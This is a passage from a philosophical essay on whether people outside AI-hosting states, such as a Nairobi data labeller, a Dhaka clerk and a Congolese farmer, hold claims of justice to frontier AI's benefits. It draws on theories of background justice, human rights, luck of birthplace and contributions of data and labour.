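Valentini defines systemic coercion so broadly that a system counts as coercive if even one person would be freer under a plausible alternative. She accepts that a democracy therefore coerces a would-be dictator and that its citizens owe him a justification, which they can easily give. So because the world economy coerces the clerk, she may ask for a justification, but deciding what would count as a good one requires a further principle.

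### Bargains that become unfair over time

Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, argues that the central question is whether the world needs a global institutional structure, rather than whether it already has an unjust one. She relies on Rawls's worry that many fair bargains can together undermine *background justice*, the conditions that keep bargaining fair. Rawls illustrated this with inheritance. Parents wrong nobody by leaving land to their children, but after several generations a few families may own most of it, and everyone else must accept their terms. No parent could predict how her bequest will combine with everyone else's.

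Ronzoni suggests that the same thing may happen across borders in tax competition between states, company relocation, and escalating tariffs. An escalating tariff is higher on more processed goods, so a country may be able to export cocoa beans cheaply but not chocolate. Her argument requires more than trade between the parties. Their bargaining positions must also be unfair, or be going to become unfair unless someone regulates the exchange.

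Tax competition weakens the statists' answer to the labeller in Nairobi, which is that she should look to Kenya for her fair share. In a hypothetical case, Kenya taxes the local profits of AI companies at 20%, a neighbouring country offers 10% to attract their offices, and Kenya cuts its rate to 8% to keep them. Neither government has broken any rule, but both now have less to spend on their citizens. The labeller still has a claim to a fair share of Kenya's revenue, but that revenue has shrunk because of a competition Kenya could not end alone. A common minimum tax would address this problem more directly than a payment from the United States.

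Ronzoni and the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler both leave open whether globalisation has already created a worldwide problem of background justice. *Cosmopolitanism and the Evolution of Institutions* (2025) argues that the problem has crossed borders for much of human history. For Ronzoni, the problem arises when dealings are so complex and intense that they are bound to make bargains unfair in the long run. On the article's account, the potential for such unfairness is enough. For example, a landowner who wonders whether she may leave her farm to her son has no adequate rule to follow, even if nobody nearby has yet built up a large estate. This difficulty arises wherever people can transfer property, and practically any trade creates it.

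If this is right, Barry's spice merchants fall within the scope of justice. The article only has to show that their bargains could eventually leave some people unable to bargain fairly, not that the merchants formed a joint enterprise. This avoids Barry's objection, but it makes the condition very easy to meet. A single shipload of pepper would bring two distant peoples under common principles before the trade had harmed anyone.

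Those principles might not require much. The article suggests that justice may require different principles within states and between them, because a world state could be unstable and would prevent separate communities from governing themselves. Trade may therefore have given nearly everyone some claim of justice against people abroad without giving anyone a claim to an equal share.

New institutions can also change what justice requires. Scheffler proposed that a practice calls for new global principles if it has profound effects, if undoing it is infeasible or undesirable, and if it creates urgent problems that states could not solve separately even if each did its duty. The article argues that industrialisation, which caused climate change, meets all three conditions. Frontier AI may come to meet them too. The last condition is the hardest to judge, but the June order is some evidence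 that frontier AI could meet it, because the Bangladeshi government could have done everything it owed its citizens and still been unable to restore the clerk's access.

### Taking part in an unjust structure

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, moves further from Rawls and argues that social processes, not political institutions, generate obligations of justice. The standard example is the clothing trade, in which shoppers, retailers and brands all help keep garment factories running, although most of them employ nobody there. On Young's account, an injustice is structural when such processes keep large groups vulnerable to domination or deprivation while giving others much greater opportunities. Trade need not do this, but when it does, everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to change it.

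*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* objects that merely taking part does not make anyone responsible. Participants seem responsible because most of them also cause the injustice to continue, benefit from it, have ties to its victims or have the power to put it right. The objection is persuasive. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe takes part in the AI economy, but she gains little from its injustices and can hardly change them. The companies that profit from it gain far more, and the governments that regulate them have far more power to change it.

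### AI as part of a society's institutions

These theories treat AI, if they cover it at all, as one product among many in the world economy. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems are part of the basic structure. Courts now use risk scores in deciding who gets bail, and welfare offices and banks use other software in deciding who receives benefits or a loan. Officials used to make these decisions alone.

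Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, gives two reasons for applying Rawls's principles to such systems. The systems affect background justice, because a credit score, for example, bases a person's future opportunities on her past choices and can compound inequality. They also profoundly affect people's life chances.

An organisation that uses AI in a major institution must therefore be able to justify it publicly, and cannot appeal only to its own private goals. Developers should test the system beforehand and explain in ordinary language how well it performs. Under the difference principle, the system should do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would. Gabriel does not think taxing those who gain from AI afterwards is enough, partly because a badly designed system can damage people's self-respect in ways that money cannot repair.

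Gabriel writes about citizens and members of society, and does not discuss foreigners. To see whether his argument covers them, suppose that a bank in Dhaka uses an American model to decide who gets a loan. Both of his reasons apply to the bank's applicants as well as to applicants in Ohio. But they make the model part of Bangladesh's basic structure, so the bank and its regulators must ask what it does for the worst-off Bangladeshis. The applicants remain outside the American basic structure, and Congress does not owe them a fair share of the revenue on this ground.

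The American developer may still owe them something. Gabriel holds that people who create technology have a duty to support just institutions and not to subvert them, and his reasons don't restrict this duty to institutions in the developer's own country. The company should therefore test whether its model works properly for Bangladeshi applicants, and give the bank explanations to pass on to them. The difference principle would be harder to apply to the model as a whole, because one model may serve banks in a hundred countries, and the design that is best for the poorest applicants in one country may be worse for those in another.

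Under Gabriel's theory, the clerk has a weaker case than the loan applicants, even if she uses AI all day and they have never knowingly used it. She uses the model to draft letters and check invoices, and no major institution uses it to decide what opportunities she gets. Gabriel finds the argument inconclusive for systems outside major institutions, such as search engines, which may affect people profoundly without affecting background justice.

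The bank example is also a problem for statists. They tell Bangladeshis to seek justice from Bangladesh, but American officials could switch off part of the system Bangladesh is supposed to use to provide it. Even someone who rejects global equality has reason to object to that power.

### Remedying an unjust world economy

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, address outsiders directly. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They keep this separate from a right to a say and from protection against risk, although they think those claims are probably valid too. One of their five arguments starts from the world economy:

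1. Principles of justice exist to divide the gains of cooperation fairly and to justify coercive rules to the people who live under them.
2. The world economy involves cooperation on a large scale, punishes those who break its rules and profoundly affects people who never agreed to it.
3. Some principles of distributive justice therefore apply to it, though perhaps weaker ones than those within a state.
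4. The world economy falls short even of the weaker principles.
5. The duty to remedy an unjust system extends to those who benefit from it and those able to help, especially when governments fail to act.
6. Technology companies benefit from the system, and advanced technology is an unusually powerful way to raise living standards.
7. The people who control advanced technology should therefore ensure that everyone benefits from it.

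To support the fourth premise, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the 650 million people who suffer from hunger and the 150 million children whose growth it has stunted. They also point to trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries, and to the international practice of letting political elites sell their countries' natural resources without constraint. Pogge argued that such practices cause much of the world's poverty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Alan Patten and Mathias Risse question whether anyone can show this without a clear baseline for comparison. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can avoid part of this dispute. If principles of justice apply to the world economy, leaving so many people hungry when feasible reforms would help may violate those principles, whatever first made those people poor.

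The move to technology in the last two steps is harder to defend. If trade rules are unfair, the direct remedy is to make them fairer, and if cash would help the farmer more than AI, she should get cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They count a share of the financial returns as a material benefit, and they stress technology partly because other remedies are not happening. Their argument therefore supports a claim to have an injustice corrected, and AI is one way to correct it or pay for correcting it. The claim would shrink if the world economy became fairer.

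Like Beitz's argument, this one covers the farmer even if she never uses AI. Her country is rich in minerals, so the rules about who may sell natural resources could affect her more than any chatbot does. For Decision C, the argument gives her a claim to a significant benefit from frontier AI, but it does not determine how large that benefit should be.

### Buying, depending and being barred

Decision B, whether to restrict foreign access, raises a different issue because a host government that restricts a model interferes with people abroad as well as keeping a benefit for its own people. What the government owes people abroad depends on their relationship to the state or the company.

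- A *buyer* pays for a service and could get something similar elsewhere.
- A *dependent* person has no realistic alternative, so whoever controls the service can leave her much worse off by changing the terms or withdrawing it.
- A *barred* person cannot have the service because a rule of the host state or the company forbids it.

Barry's account works well for buyers. They can demand an honest price and the service they paid for, and they can go to a competitor if the seller stops offering that service.

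Dependent people have a further complaint, which *neo-republicans* explain best. These philosophers think social institutions should protect people from *domination*, or being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave whose owner never interferes with him is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. Similarly, a firm that cannot work without one American model has grounds for complaint before anyone cuts it off. It could ask for published criteria for cutting off access, advance notice, a way to appeal, and help developing an alternative to end its dependence. Most neo-republicans would make the firm's own state responsible for protecting it, and would use international institutions to prevent states from dominating one another.

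When a host government bars people from a model, they face interactional coercion in Valentini's sense. Before the June order, Anthropic was willing to sell and foreigners were willing to buy. The US Commerce Department knowingly stopped them. This differs from a shopkeeper's refusal to sell her own goods, because the department prevented a deal between other people. Unlike Blake's later definition, Valentini's test compares the clerk's situation with what it would have been without the order, so it can be applied without first deciding whether she had a claim to the model.

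The June episode shows that a host government can bar outsiders. It is much weaker evidence of dependence, because the models were only three days old and hardly anyone could have come to rely on them. The order did not cover the older models that people had been using the week before. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also judge that many standard uses of AI may not yet be necessary for securing human rights, and they note that two billion people lack internet access. Outsiders would be in a far worse position if an order covered every American model after companies had spent years reorganising their work around those models.

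| | Buying | Depending | Barred by an order like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter, United States** | If she subscribes to a model | If her work relies on a model she can't replace | No, though she may lose access as a side effect |
| **Data labeller, Nairobi** | No, she sells her work | On her contract, if she can't find similar work | Yes, and she loses the contract if it requires access |
| **Clerk, Dhaka** | Through her employer | If her employer can't switch to another model at a reasonable cost | Yes |
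| **Farmer, eastern Congo** | No | Only indirectly, for example if her clinic relies on a model | Yes, but without internet access she loses little |

The clerk can demand a reason for the order that takes her interests into account. The risk of cyberattacks might be one, but an American could misuse the models just as easily, so that risk alone doesn't explain why access should depend on nationality. Officials might answer that they can prosecute a hacker in Ohio more easily than one in Dhaka. That difference is relevant, but they would have to state it publicly, and an unpublished letter gave her no reason. A foreign company missing from the list of trusted partners could also ask how officials chose the partners.

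If the clerk also depends on the model, she has a claim to notice and to time to move her work elsewhere, though in an emergency officials may have to act first and hear appeals later. The labeller has a similar complaint if she loses the contract because of the order. Neither woman can insist on the same access as an American, and a restriction with good public reasons and a fair transition might satisfy both claims even if it leaves them without the model. The farmer has little to complain about in Decision B unless someone she relies on loses access.

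A powerful state cannot escape the clerk's claim by cutting its ties with foreigners, because the cut-off is what it has to justify to her. She would still live under many of the same trade rules as Americans, and any unfairness from past dealings would remain. But a state that had never let foreigners use its models would have made nobody abroad dependent on them.

Theories that base claims on ties face a deeper problem with people who have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the lost city of Atlantis suddenly appearing. Statists and those who appeal to global institutions would agree that its people had no claims of distributive justice against anyone else, because they had never shared an institution with outsiders. The farmer is not in that position, because her country trades with the rest of the world. But if her claims depend on those ties, they would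 weaken as the ties weakened, even if she remained just as poor.

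## Claims every person has simply as a human being

Some cosmopolitans think that people have claims of justice because they are human, with human needs and an interest in running their own lives. On this view, such claims don't depend on ties at all, so the farmer in eastern Congo would keep all of hers even if her country stopped trading with the rest of the world.

### An island across the channel

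Caney (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism and Justice*, imagines an island whose people are very poor. A rich society on the mainland can see them through telescopes but has never traded with them or affected their environment. The mainlanders do not keep the islanders out, since the water is too dangerous for the islanders to cross. The mainlanders could end the islanders' poverty at a reasonable cost. Caney thinks justice requires them to do so, because a needy islander differs from a needy mainlander only in where she lives.

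Darrel Moellendorf had objected that such a view would give people duties of justice to intelligent beings on a planet orbiting a distant star. Caney replied that this sounds absurd mainly because helping them would be impossible or enormously expensive, which isn't true of the island.

A statist can agree that the mainlanders must help and call the duty humanitarian, as Nagel would. The example is also persuasive largely because the islanders are poor, so it doesn't show that inequality between strangers is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests that idea with a different version of the Atlantis case. Suppose the world has become perfectly just, and Atlantis then rises from the sea. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds, which make her much richer than the average person. Someone who thinks all humans have claims to equality must say that the Atlanteans owe everyone else a share,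 and that a just world became unjust when its people learned of richer strangers, which few people would accept.

Caney has a separate argument about inequality:

1. Nobody should have worse opportunities because of her class or ethnicity.
2. This is either because people are not responsible for these characteristics or because the characteristics don't correspond to anything that could entitle someone to more, such as need, effort or talent.
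3. Both explanations apply to nationality as well.
4. Nobody should therefore have worse opportunities because of her nationality.

The same reasoning counts against Beitz and others who base claims on economic ties, since it is also an accident which economic system a person is born into.

The British political philosopher David Miller objects that people are often not responsible for being in need either, yet a government rightly treats them differently from everyone else. Caney answers that he objects to worse opportunities, not to different treatment, and that extra help keeps people in need from having worse opportunities. This answers Miller but not Nagel, who thought that accidents of birth lead to injustice only through institutions people are forced to obey.

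Kok-Chor Tan starts from the fact that states expect foreigners to respect their borders, which presupposes a global order that gives borders moral weight. He thinks people could reasonably reject an order that turns accidents of birth into advantages for some. Statists should find his argument harder to dismiss, since it starts from a demand that states themselves make. But it is less clear that it covers Caney's islanders, because nobody has yet demanded anything of them.

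Caney thinks that ties can still affect what people can claim. If better transport makes it affordable to bring medicine to a remote part of Indonesia, people there can claim medicine they could not claim before. The internet similarly lets a company serve the clerk in Dhaka cheaply, so she may be able to claim access to an AI model sooner than the farmer, who needs help more but is harder to reach.

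### The Central Claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind, begin their case for sharing technology with two inventions. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. In 1959, an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties.

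Their *Central Claim* is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. A technology counts as advanced if it could transform many aspects of life and create enormous value when people distribute and use it well. If AI turned out to do neither, the Central Claim might not apply to it. A material benefit is something a person actually receives. A free chatbot therefore does not satisfy the farmer's claim while she has no internet access, but a clinic that uses AI to treat her better might. The Central Claim doesn't require equal shares. Developers may deserve more than others, but they have no right to keep the whole benefit.

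The Central Claim is to a share of AI's benefits, not a say in how AI is developed or used. A company could satisfy it by giving everyone alive something valuable while making every decision itself. The clerk would then have no complaint under this claim if the company trained its next model without consulting her. A worldwide vote on how to use AI would not satisfy the claim if the majority voted to keep the benefits from everyone else.

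### Human rights and the right to science

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) contains something close to the Central Claim. Article 27, reproduced in Porsdam and Porsdam Mann's *The Right to Science*, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". It also protects authors' "moral and material interests", including in scientific work. Latin American delegates championed the right to share because they thought poorer countries needed access to science to develop. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas 2023) quotes an earlier text, from December 1945, that let everyone share in the benefits of inventions on conditions that gave inventors a fair return. It also required states to prevent patents from creating monopolies that might shut people out.

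The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is, and it contains a similar right. China ratified the covenant in 2001, according to WIPO's treaty record, *经济、社会及文化权利国际公约*. The United States has signed but not ratified it, according to the Center for HIV Law and Policy.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the covenant, gives its fullest account of this right in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). The committee counts technology among the benefits of science and says that states should share these benefits with other countries, especially poorer ones, and should regulate how companies under their control behave abroad. A state may limit the right only by law, for the general welfare and in proportion to its aim, and must choose the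 least restrictive means that would work. If China barred foreigners from its models, it would arguably have to meet these tests. The United States has not accepted them, so the clerk could not have used the covenant against the June order.

The committee reads the right as including a part in decisions about the direction of science, so it does not separate sharing from governing as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do. It notes that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of Article 27 refer to participating in scientific advancement where the English text has "share". Its interpretation carries weight but does not itself bind states.

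Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights is a moral one and relies on a short list of rights:

1. Everyone has a right to the basics of a decent life, such as food, health care, shelter and education.
2. A person who lacks these has a claim to the technology that would secure them, if it is necessary for that purpose or is the best feasible means.
3. Some advanced technologies meet this condition, and more may come to do so.
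4. People who lack the basics therefore have a claim to benefit from those technologies.

Much depends on the second premise. A drug may be the only way to stop deaths in an epidemic, but few uses of AI are necessary in that sense. If being the best feasible means is enough, AI may qualify more often, but someone would have to show that it helps the farmer more than an ordinary clinic or better seed would.

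Everyone has these rights, but they give a claim to technology only to people whose rights are unmet. The farmer may well have such a claim, but the clerk may not. The claim ends once the person has enough, although what counts as enough can rise. If AI made accurate diagnosis cheap and routine, the right to health might come to include it. AI can also push people below the minimum. Sahebi and Formosa (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* that AI is making a life of dignity harder to achieve worldwide. If so, some people need protection from AI before they need a share of it.

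Philosophers disagree about who bears the duty. On one view, each state is responsible for its own residents, and if it fails, the duty passes to richer states or other capable parties. On another, everyone, including companies, has the duty from the start but may choose how to fulfil it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that on either view developers may have to do more when others do too little. The farmer could still find it hard to say which company owes her anything, because each could reply that it had chosen to help someone else.

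### Great benefit at small cost

In a well-known example by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child with minimal effort. The passer-by must do so, and Singer argued that people who can save distant strangers just as easily have the same duty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply a similar principle to technology:

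1. Anyone who can achieve something extraordinarily good at little cost to herself ought to do it.
2. The people who control an advanced technology can often achieve this by spreading its benefits widely.
3. They therefore ought to spread its benefits widely.

Act consequentialists, who think people must always bring about the best overall result, would reach this conclusion without limiting how much people must sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add this limit because many philosophers find act consequentialism too demanding.

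Frontier AI costs a great deal to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the cost relative to the gain matters most. Volvo, for example, gave up royalties on its seat belt, and the design has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

This reply makes the first premise much more demanding. Singer's example is convincing because wet clothes are a trivial loss. Suppose a company could create $1 trillion of benefits for other people by giving up $10 billion. The cost is small relative to the gain but large in absolute terms, and a principle that requires such sacrifices is close to the act consequentialism that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh wanted to do without. The philosopher Richard Miller, whom they cite, holds that the absolute cost matters however much others gain.

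Serving one more user costs a company very little compared with training the model. But companies that expected to give away most of a model's value might never train it, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want institutions that spread the benefits and still pay developers a fair return.

The argument applies to benefits of every kind. It still holds after people's basic needs are met, but it weakens as they become better off, because the same help does them less good. The duty falls on anyone who can do great good cheaply, which often means the people who control the technology. But it may not lead them to help everyone, because a company with a fixed budget might do more good by serving a hundred clerks in Dhaka than by bringing electricity and an internet connection to one farm in Congo.

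A duty to do good also does not always give anyone a claim. People who ought to give to charity do not wrong each charity they pass over. The drowning child does seem to have a claim, but the child's life is at stake and only one person is there to help. In emergencies like that, human rights already give a person a claim. The clerk cannot show that a company owes her a better tool for her work merely because giving it to her would do a lot of good.

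### The luck of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue from such differences:

1. It is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.
2. Nobody chooses her birthplace, but it has an enormous effect on her prospects.
3. Fortunate people have a responsibility to make the world fairer.
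4. Access to advanced technology has a large effect on prosperity, and unequal access helps to keep poor countries behind.
5. Fortunate people should therefore use advanced technology, or the wealth it creates, to give others a fairer chance.

The argument does not depend on why some countries are poor, including the disputed question of whether rich countries caused their poverty. It also applies to people who have enough. The clerk in Dhaka may have a secure job and still have much worse prospects than an equally able clerk in Ohio, and her claim lasts as long as that inequality does.

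Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe this argument as universal. It compares everyone's prospects, but only people with bad luck have claims under it, so an American voter born into a comfortable family has none. On some accounts, states have a duty to meet these claims through transfers and reform of global institutions; others extend the duty to individuals and companies.

Many people would accept that birthplace is unfair and still deny that anyone must compensate for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness is at least a weighty reason for action. Another awkward implication of the first premise is that a host state could reduce inequality by deleting its models, which might help nobody. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh need their other arguments to explain why the state should share the models instead.

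### From the arguments to the decisions

| | Human rights | Great benefit at small cost | Luck of birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter, United States** | A claim only if she lacks the basics | Others should help her if it costs them little; weaker if she is well off | No claim if she was born into a comfortable family |
| **Data labeller, Nairobi** | A claim if her wage doesn't cover the basics | Others should help her if it costs them little | A claim to fairer prospects |
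| **Clerk, Dhaka** | Probably no claim at present | Others should help her, and she is cheap to reach | A claim to fairer prospects |
| **Farmer, eastern Congo** | Probably the strongest claim of the four | Help would do her the most good but may cost the most | A strong claim to fairer prospects |

The arguments matter most for Decision C, how to spend the tax revenue from AI. The claim from human rights resembles the statists' minimum because it would not grow with the revenue. Under the argument from birthplace, outsiders' share should grow if rising revenue widens the gap between Americans' prospects and everyone else's.

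Congress could still treat the voter and the farmer differently. Caney suggests that everyone might have the same entitlements, while each state has a general duty towards everyone and a special duty to secure the entitlements of its own citizens. Congress could then spend more on Americans if other governments could provide for their own people. The Congolese government has far less money, so the general duty matters more for the farmer.

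For Decision B, whether to restrict foreign access, these arguments give a host government reasons to keep its models available, but a serious risk of cyberattacks could outweigh those reasons. The arguments are less useful for Decision A because they are mainly about who should benefit from a technology. None of them gives the farmer a right to stop a company from training a more capable model, and the prospect of large benefits may even count in favour of training it.

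### What developers are entitled to keep

The American philosopher Robert Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly, including through voluntary exchange, and that a state violates their rights if it takes these holdings to distribute them more equally. AI companies buy processors, hire staff and sell to willing customers, so on this view their profits may belong entirely to them. The Chamberlens would also have wronged nobody, since mothers were no worse off than if the family had never invented forceps.

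Nozick's view does not help statists, because if the companies fully own their wealth, the American voter has no claim to a fair share of it either. His view also suggests that the June order needed a strong justification, because it prevented a sale between a willing seller and willing buyers. The clerk could therefore complain about Decision B, even though she would have no claim under Decision C.

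Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that owning something gives everyone else a duty to leave it alone. A defender of exclusive rights must therefore explain how one person's invention can impose a duty on billions of people who never agreed to it. This argument works well against patents, which can stop people from making things with their own materials. It is less effective against a company that keeps its model on its own computers, since outsiders have to do little more than not steal it.

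The case for some reward is stronger than the case for an exclusive right. The UN committee accepts that patents encourage research, but calls intellectual property "a social product" and says states must prevent it from making essential medicines unaffordable. Other libertarians, including Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan, argue that economic freedom would help poor people more than attempts to narrow the gap between rich and poor. If they are right, a state should change how it helps the farmer, but she may still have a claim to help.

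### Technology or money

Money has an advantage over technology because a farmer who receives it can decide for herself what to buy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that aid often comes with conditions that suit the donor, and that technology can reach people whose institutions work badly. They point to mobile phones, which have helped people in poorer countries earn a living and get information and health care. But many people bought those phones, so the example also supports raising incomes.

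Some goods also affect whether others treat a person as an equal. Adam Smith observed that even a poor worker in 18th-century Britain needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame. If employers come to expect every applicant to work with AI, someone without access to it may suffer a similar disadvantage.

Money also can't buy what a government forbids anyone to sell. A payment might have compensated the clerk for lost work, but it could not have bought her access to Fable 5 unless the June order changed.

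### Countries that made different choices

Rawls argued against global equality partly through an example of two countries that start with the same wealth and population and have decent institutions. One saves more and industrialises, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral way of life. Decades later, the first country is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, because each had made its own choice. David Miller similarly argues that self-governing nations are responsible for the results of their policies.

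Caney replies that the example counts against strict equality more than against a global difference principle. Governments could design trade and tax rules to help the world's poorest people as much as possible, given how countries are likely to behave, and still let each country bear some of the results of its decisions.

Caney also objects, as other critics of Rawls do, that people would be poor because of policies they had no say in. Rawls and Miller can answer that they guarantee everyone a minimum. Caney replies that a low minimum leaves much of the unfairness in place, while a high one brings their position much closer to his.

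Suppose two countries had the same income in 2010. One invested in universities, power stations and data centres and became a host state, while the other spent its money on clinics and primary schools. By 2040 the host state is twice as rich as the other country. Its government can appeal to national responsibility only if the other country had a real choice. That country must have been able to afford the investment without neglecting urgent needs, and had some reason to expect it to pay off. Its people must have had a say, and other states must not have blocked the investment, for example by refusing to sell the country processors.

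A rich democracy with good universities and plenty of electricity may meet all these conditions. If it decided not to invest in AI, its citizens have a weak complaint about being poorer than Americans. A country like Congo is in a very different position. Building data centres instead of clinics would have been a terrible choice even if the money had been enough, and engineers trained in poor countries often leave for richer ones. A former dictator's debts may also limit what the country can spend, because under what Pogge calls the *international borrowing privilege*, anyone who holds power in a country can borrow in its name and leave later governments to repay the loans.

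AI also differs from Rawls's example in that a country building it could make others poorer, whereas his industrialising country does not make the pastoral one poorer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains poorer countries have made from joining the world economy. If a model trained in the United States replaces the clerk in Dhaka, she loses her job because of American investment in AI. Bangladesh's own spending decisions do not justify leaving her to bear that loss alone.

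## Claims from what AI is made of: knowledge, data, labour and minerals

The claims people have simply as human beings don't depend on their having helped to build AI, but many outsiders did help. The labeller in Nairobi prepared training data, the clerk in Dhaka may have written posts that a developer later collected, and Congolese mines produce metals that electronics makers need. If developers haven't given these people a fair return, some of them have an ordinary claim, like that of a builder whose customer hasn't paid.

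Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the name *global tree of knowledge* for the world's accumulated knowledge and for the people and institutions that keep adding to it. They draw two arguments from it for their Central Claim, one about what earlier generations left behind and one about what people contribute today.

### Knowledge from earlier generations

Computers run on ideas that Gottfried Leibniz and George Boole worked out long before anyone could build one. The historical argument starts from debts of this kind:

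1. AI developers could not have built their systems without a stock of knowledge that no single company or country could have produced.
2. People built up this stock through a shared practice that aims to benefit humanity. One of its norms is that those who draw on the stock should also add to it.
3. AI developers draw on it heavily and profit from it.
4. They therefore owe something back.
5. Publishing their findings may be dangerous, or may not be enough, so they should also spread the material benefits widely.

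Robert Nozick denied that benefiting from a public good creates a debt. In his example, some neighbours set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. Nozick thought that a resident who has enjoyed the programmes but never agreed to join has no duty to take her turn. He was arguing against the *principle of fair play*, which requires people who benefit from a joint enterprise to bear a fair share of its burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* also reports A. John Simmons's related point that merely receiving a benefit differs from accepting it and is not enough to create a duty.

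Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that developers, unlike the passive recipients in Nozick's example, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make commercial products from it. This is a good answer, because a company that copies much of the internet cannot complain that someone forced the benefit on it.

But active use doesn't determine what the user owes. An engineer who designs bridges uses Newton's laws every day, and few people think she owes the world part of her fee. Scientists let anyone use published knowledge for free, and the norm in the second premise is that users contribute more knowledge in return. A developer that publishes its methods arguably meets that norm. The argument is more convincing against a company that uses shared knowledge but keeps its own discoveries secret.

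It is also unclear who should receive the payment, since contributors such as Leibniz and Boole are dead. Under the principle of fair play, people owe their share to others who cooperate in the enterprise, which covers scientists and teachers more clearly than the farmer in eastern Congo. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest investing in the education and health of people who will sustain science in future, partly because many people who could become inventors grow up without the means to do so. By that reasoning, the farmer's children may have a stronger claim than she does.

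### Text and images from the internet

The argument from present contributions does not depend on debts to the dead:

1. Everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get a fair return.
2. Almost everyone contributes to AI, at least indirectly, for example by writing online, mining metals, teaching or paying taxes.
3. Wages, prices and taxes do not give all these people a fair return.
4. Nobody can measure each contribution separately.
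5. The best practical way to give contributors their due is to make sure that everyone benefits.

The third premise is most plausible for online text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to hire people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, and most of the people who wrote it received nothing.

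Where developers do pay for data, the money usually goes to whoever holds a large collection of it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public data deals. Those with published prices were worth $677.3 million in total. Only six of the 73 mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the content, and a dollar figure was public for only one of those six, at $2,500. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote its posts.

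Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI companies to the English landowners who turned common land into private property between about 1600 and 1800. He estimates that the people who built the information commons are now due to receive money in the low billions of dollars, most of it from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books. The comparison is imperfect, as he acknowledges, because villagers could no longer graze their cows on enclosed land, while a blogger still has her blog after a company copies it. Her complaint is stronger if she then loses readers or work to the model.

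Williams also uses Kandpal and Raffel's estimate to infer that training text accounts for most of a model's value. This doesn't follow, because the cost of replacing an input is different from the share of the product's value that it creates. A model needs both text and processors, so there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Many authors also wrote for their own reasons and let anyone read their work for free. They may deserve some return, but the estimate doesn't show that developers owe them what it would have cost to commission the work.

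The philosopher Mathias Risse describes data as "collectively generated patterns". This fits language models well, since deleting one person's posts would hardly change a model, but deleting everyone's would leave nothing to train on. If each author could claim only for the difference her own text made, almost nobody could claim anything, even though together they supplied something essential. It therefore makes more sense to think of one debt to a very large group than of millions of separate debts.

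Paying creators for training data can also lead AI to displace them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside AI content trained on it. Without payment for training data, the platform has to keep both creators' sales high enough that neither leaves with her data. If it must pay for the data, that income is enough to keep them. The platform then raises the price of their work, and AI takes all the weaker creator's sales. Both creators earn more overall, but the weaker one now earns only from supplying data to the AI that replaced her. The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which people usually can't do once a company has copied their posts.

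### Paid labelling work

Labellers differ from most online authors because they agreed to work on AI and received a wage. Nozick would say that this settles their claim. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites pay of about $8 a day at Samasource, a labelling company that made $19 million in 2019, and median earnings of about $2 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks. These figures are several years old, and rates vary widely, from about $1 to $50 an hour for annotation according to Kandpal and Raffel.

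The contrast between $8 and $19 million proves little by itself, because it compares one worker's day with a company's year. Chan and colleagues accept that $8 a day may be a living wage in some places. Their evidence about bargaining power is more important. On Mechanical Turk, the client sets the price, can reject finished work and can understate how long a task will take. Workers also spend many unpaid hours looking for tasks. Someone who works under such terms can reasonably say that she is owed more than her wage, even if she agreed to that wage.

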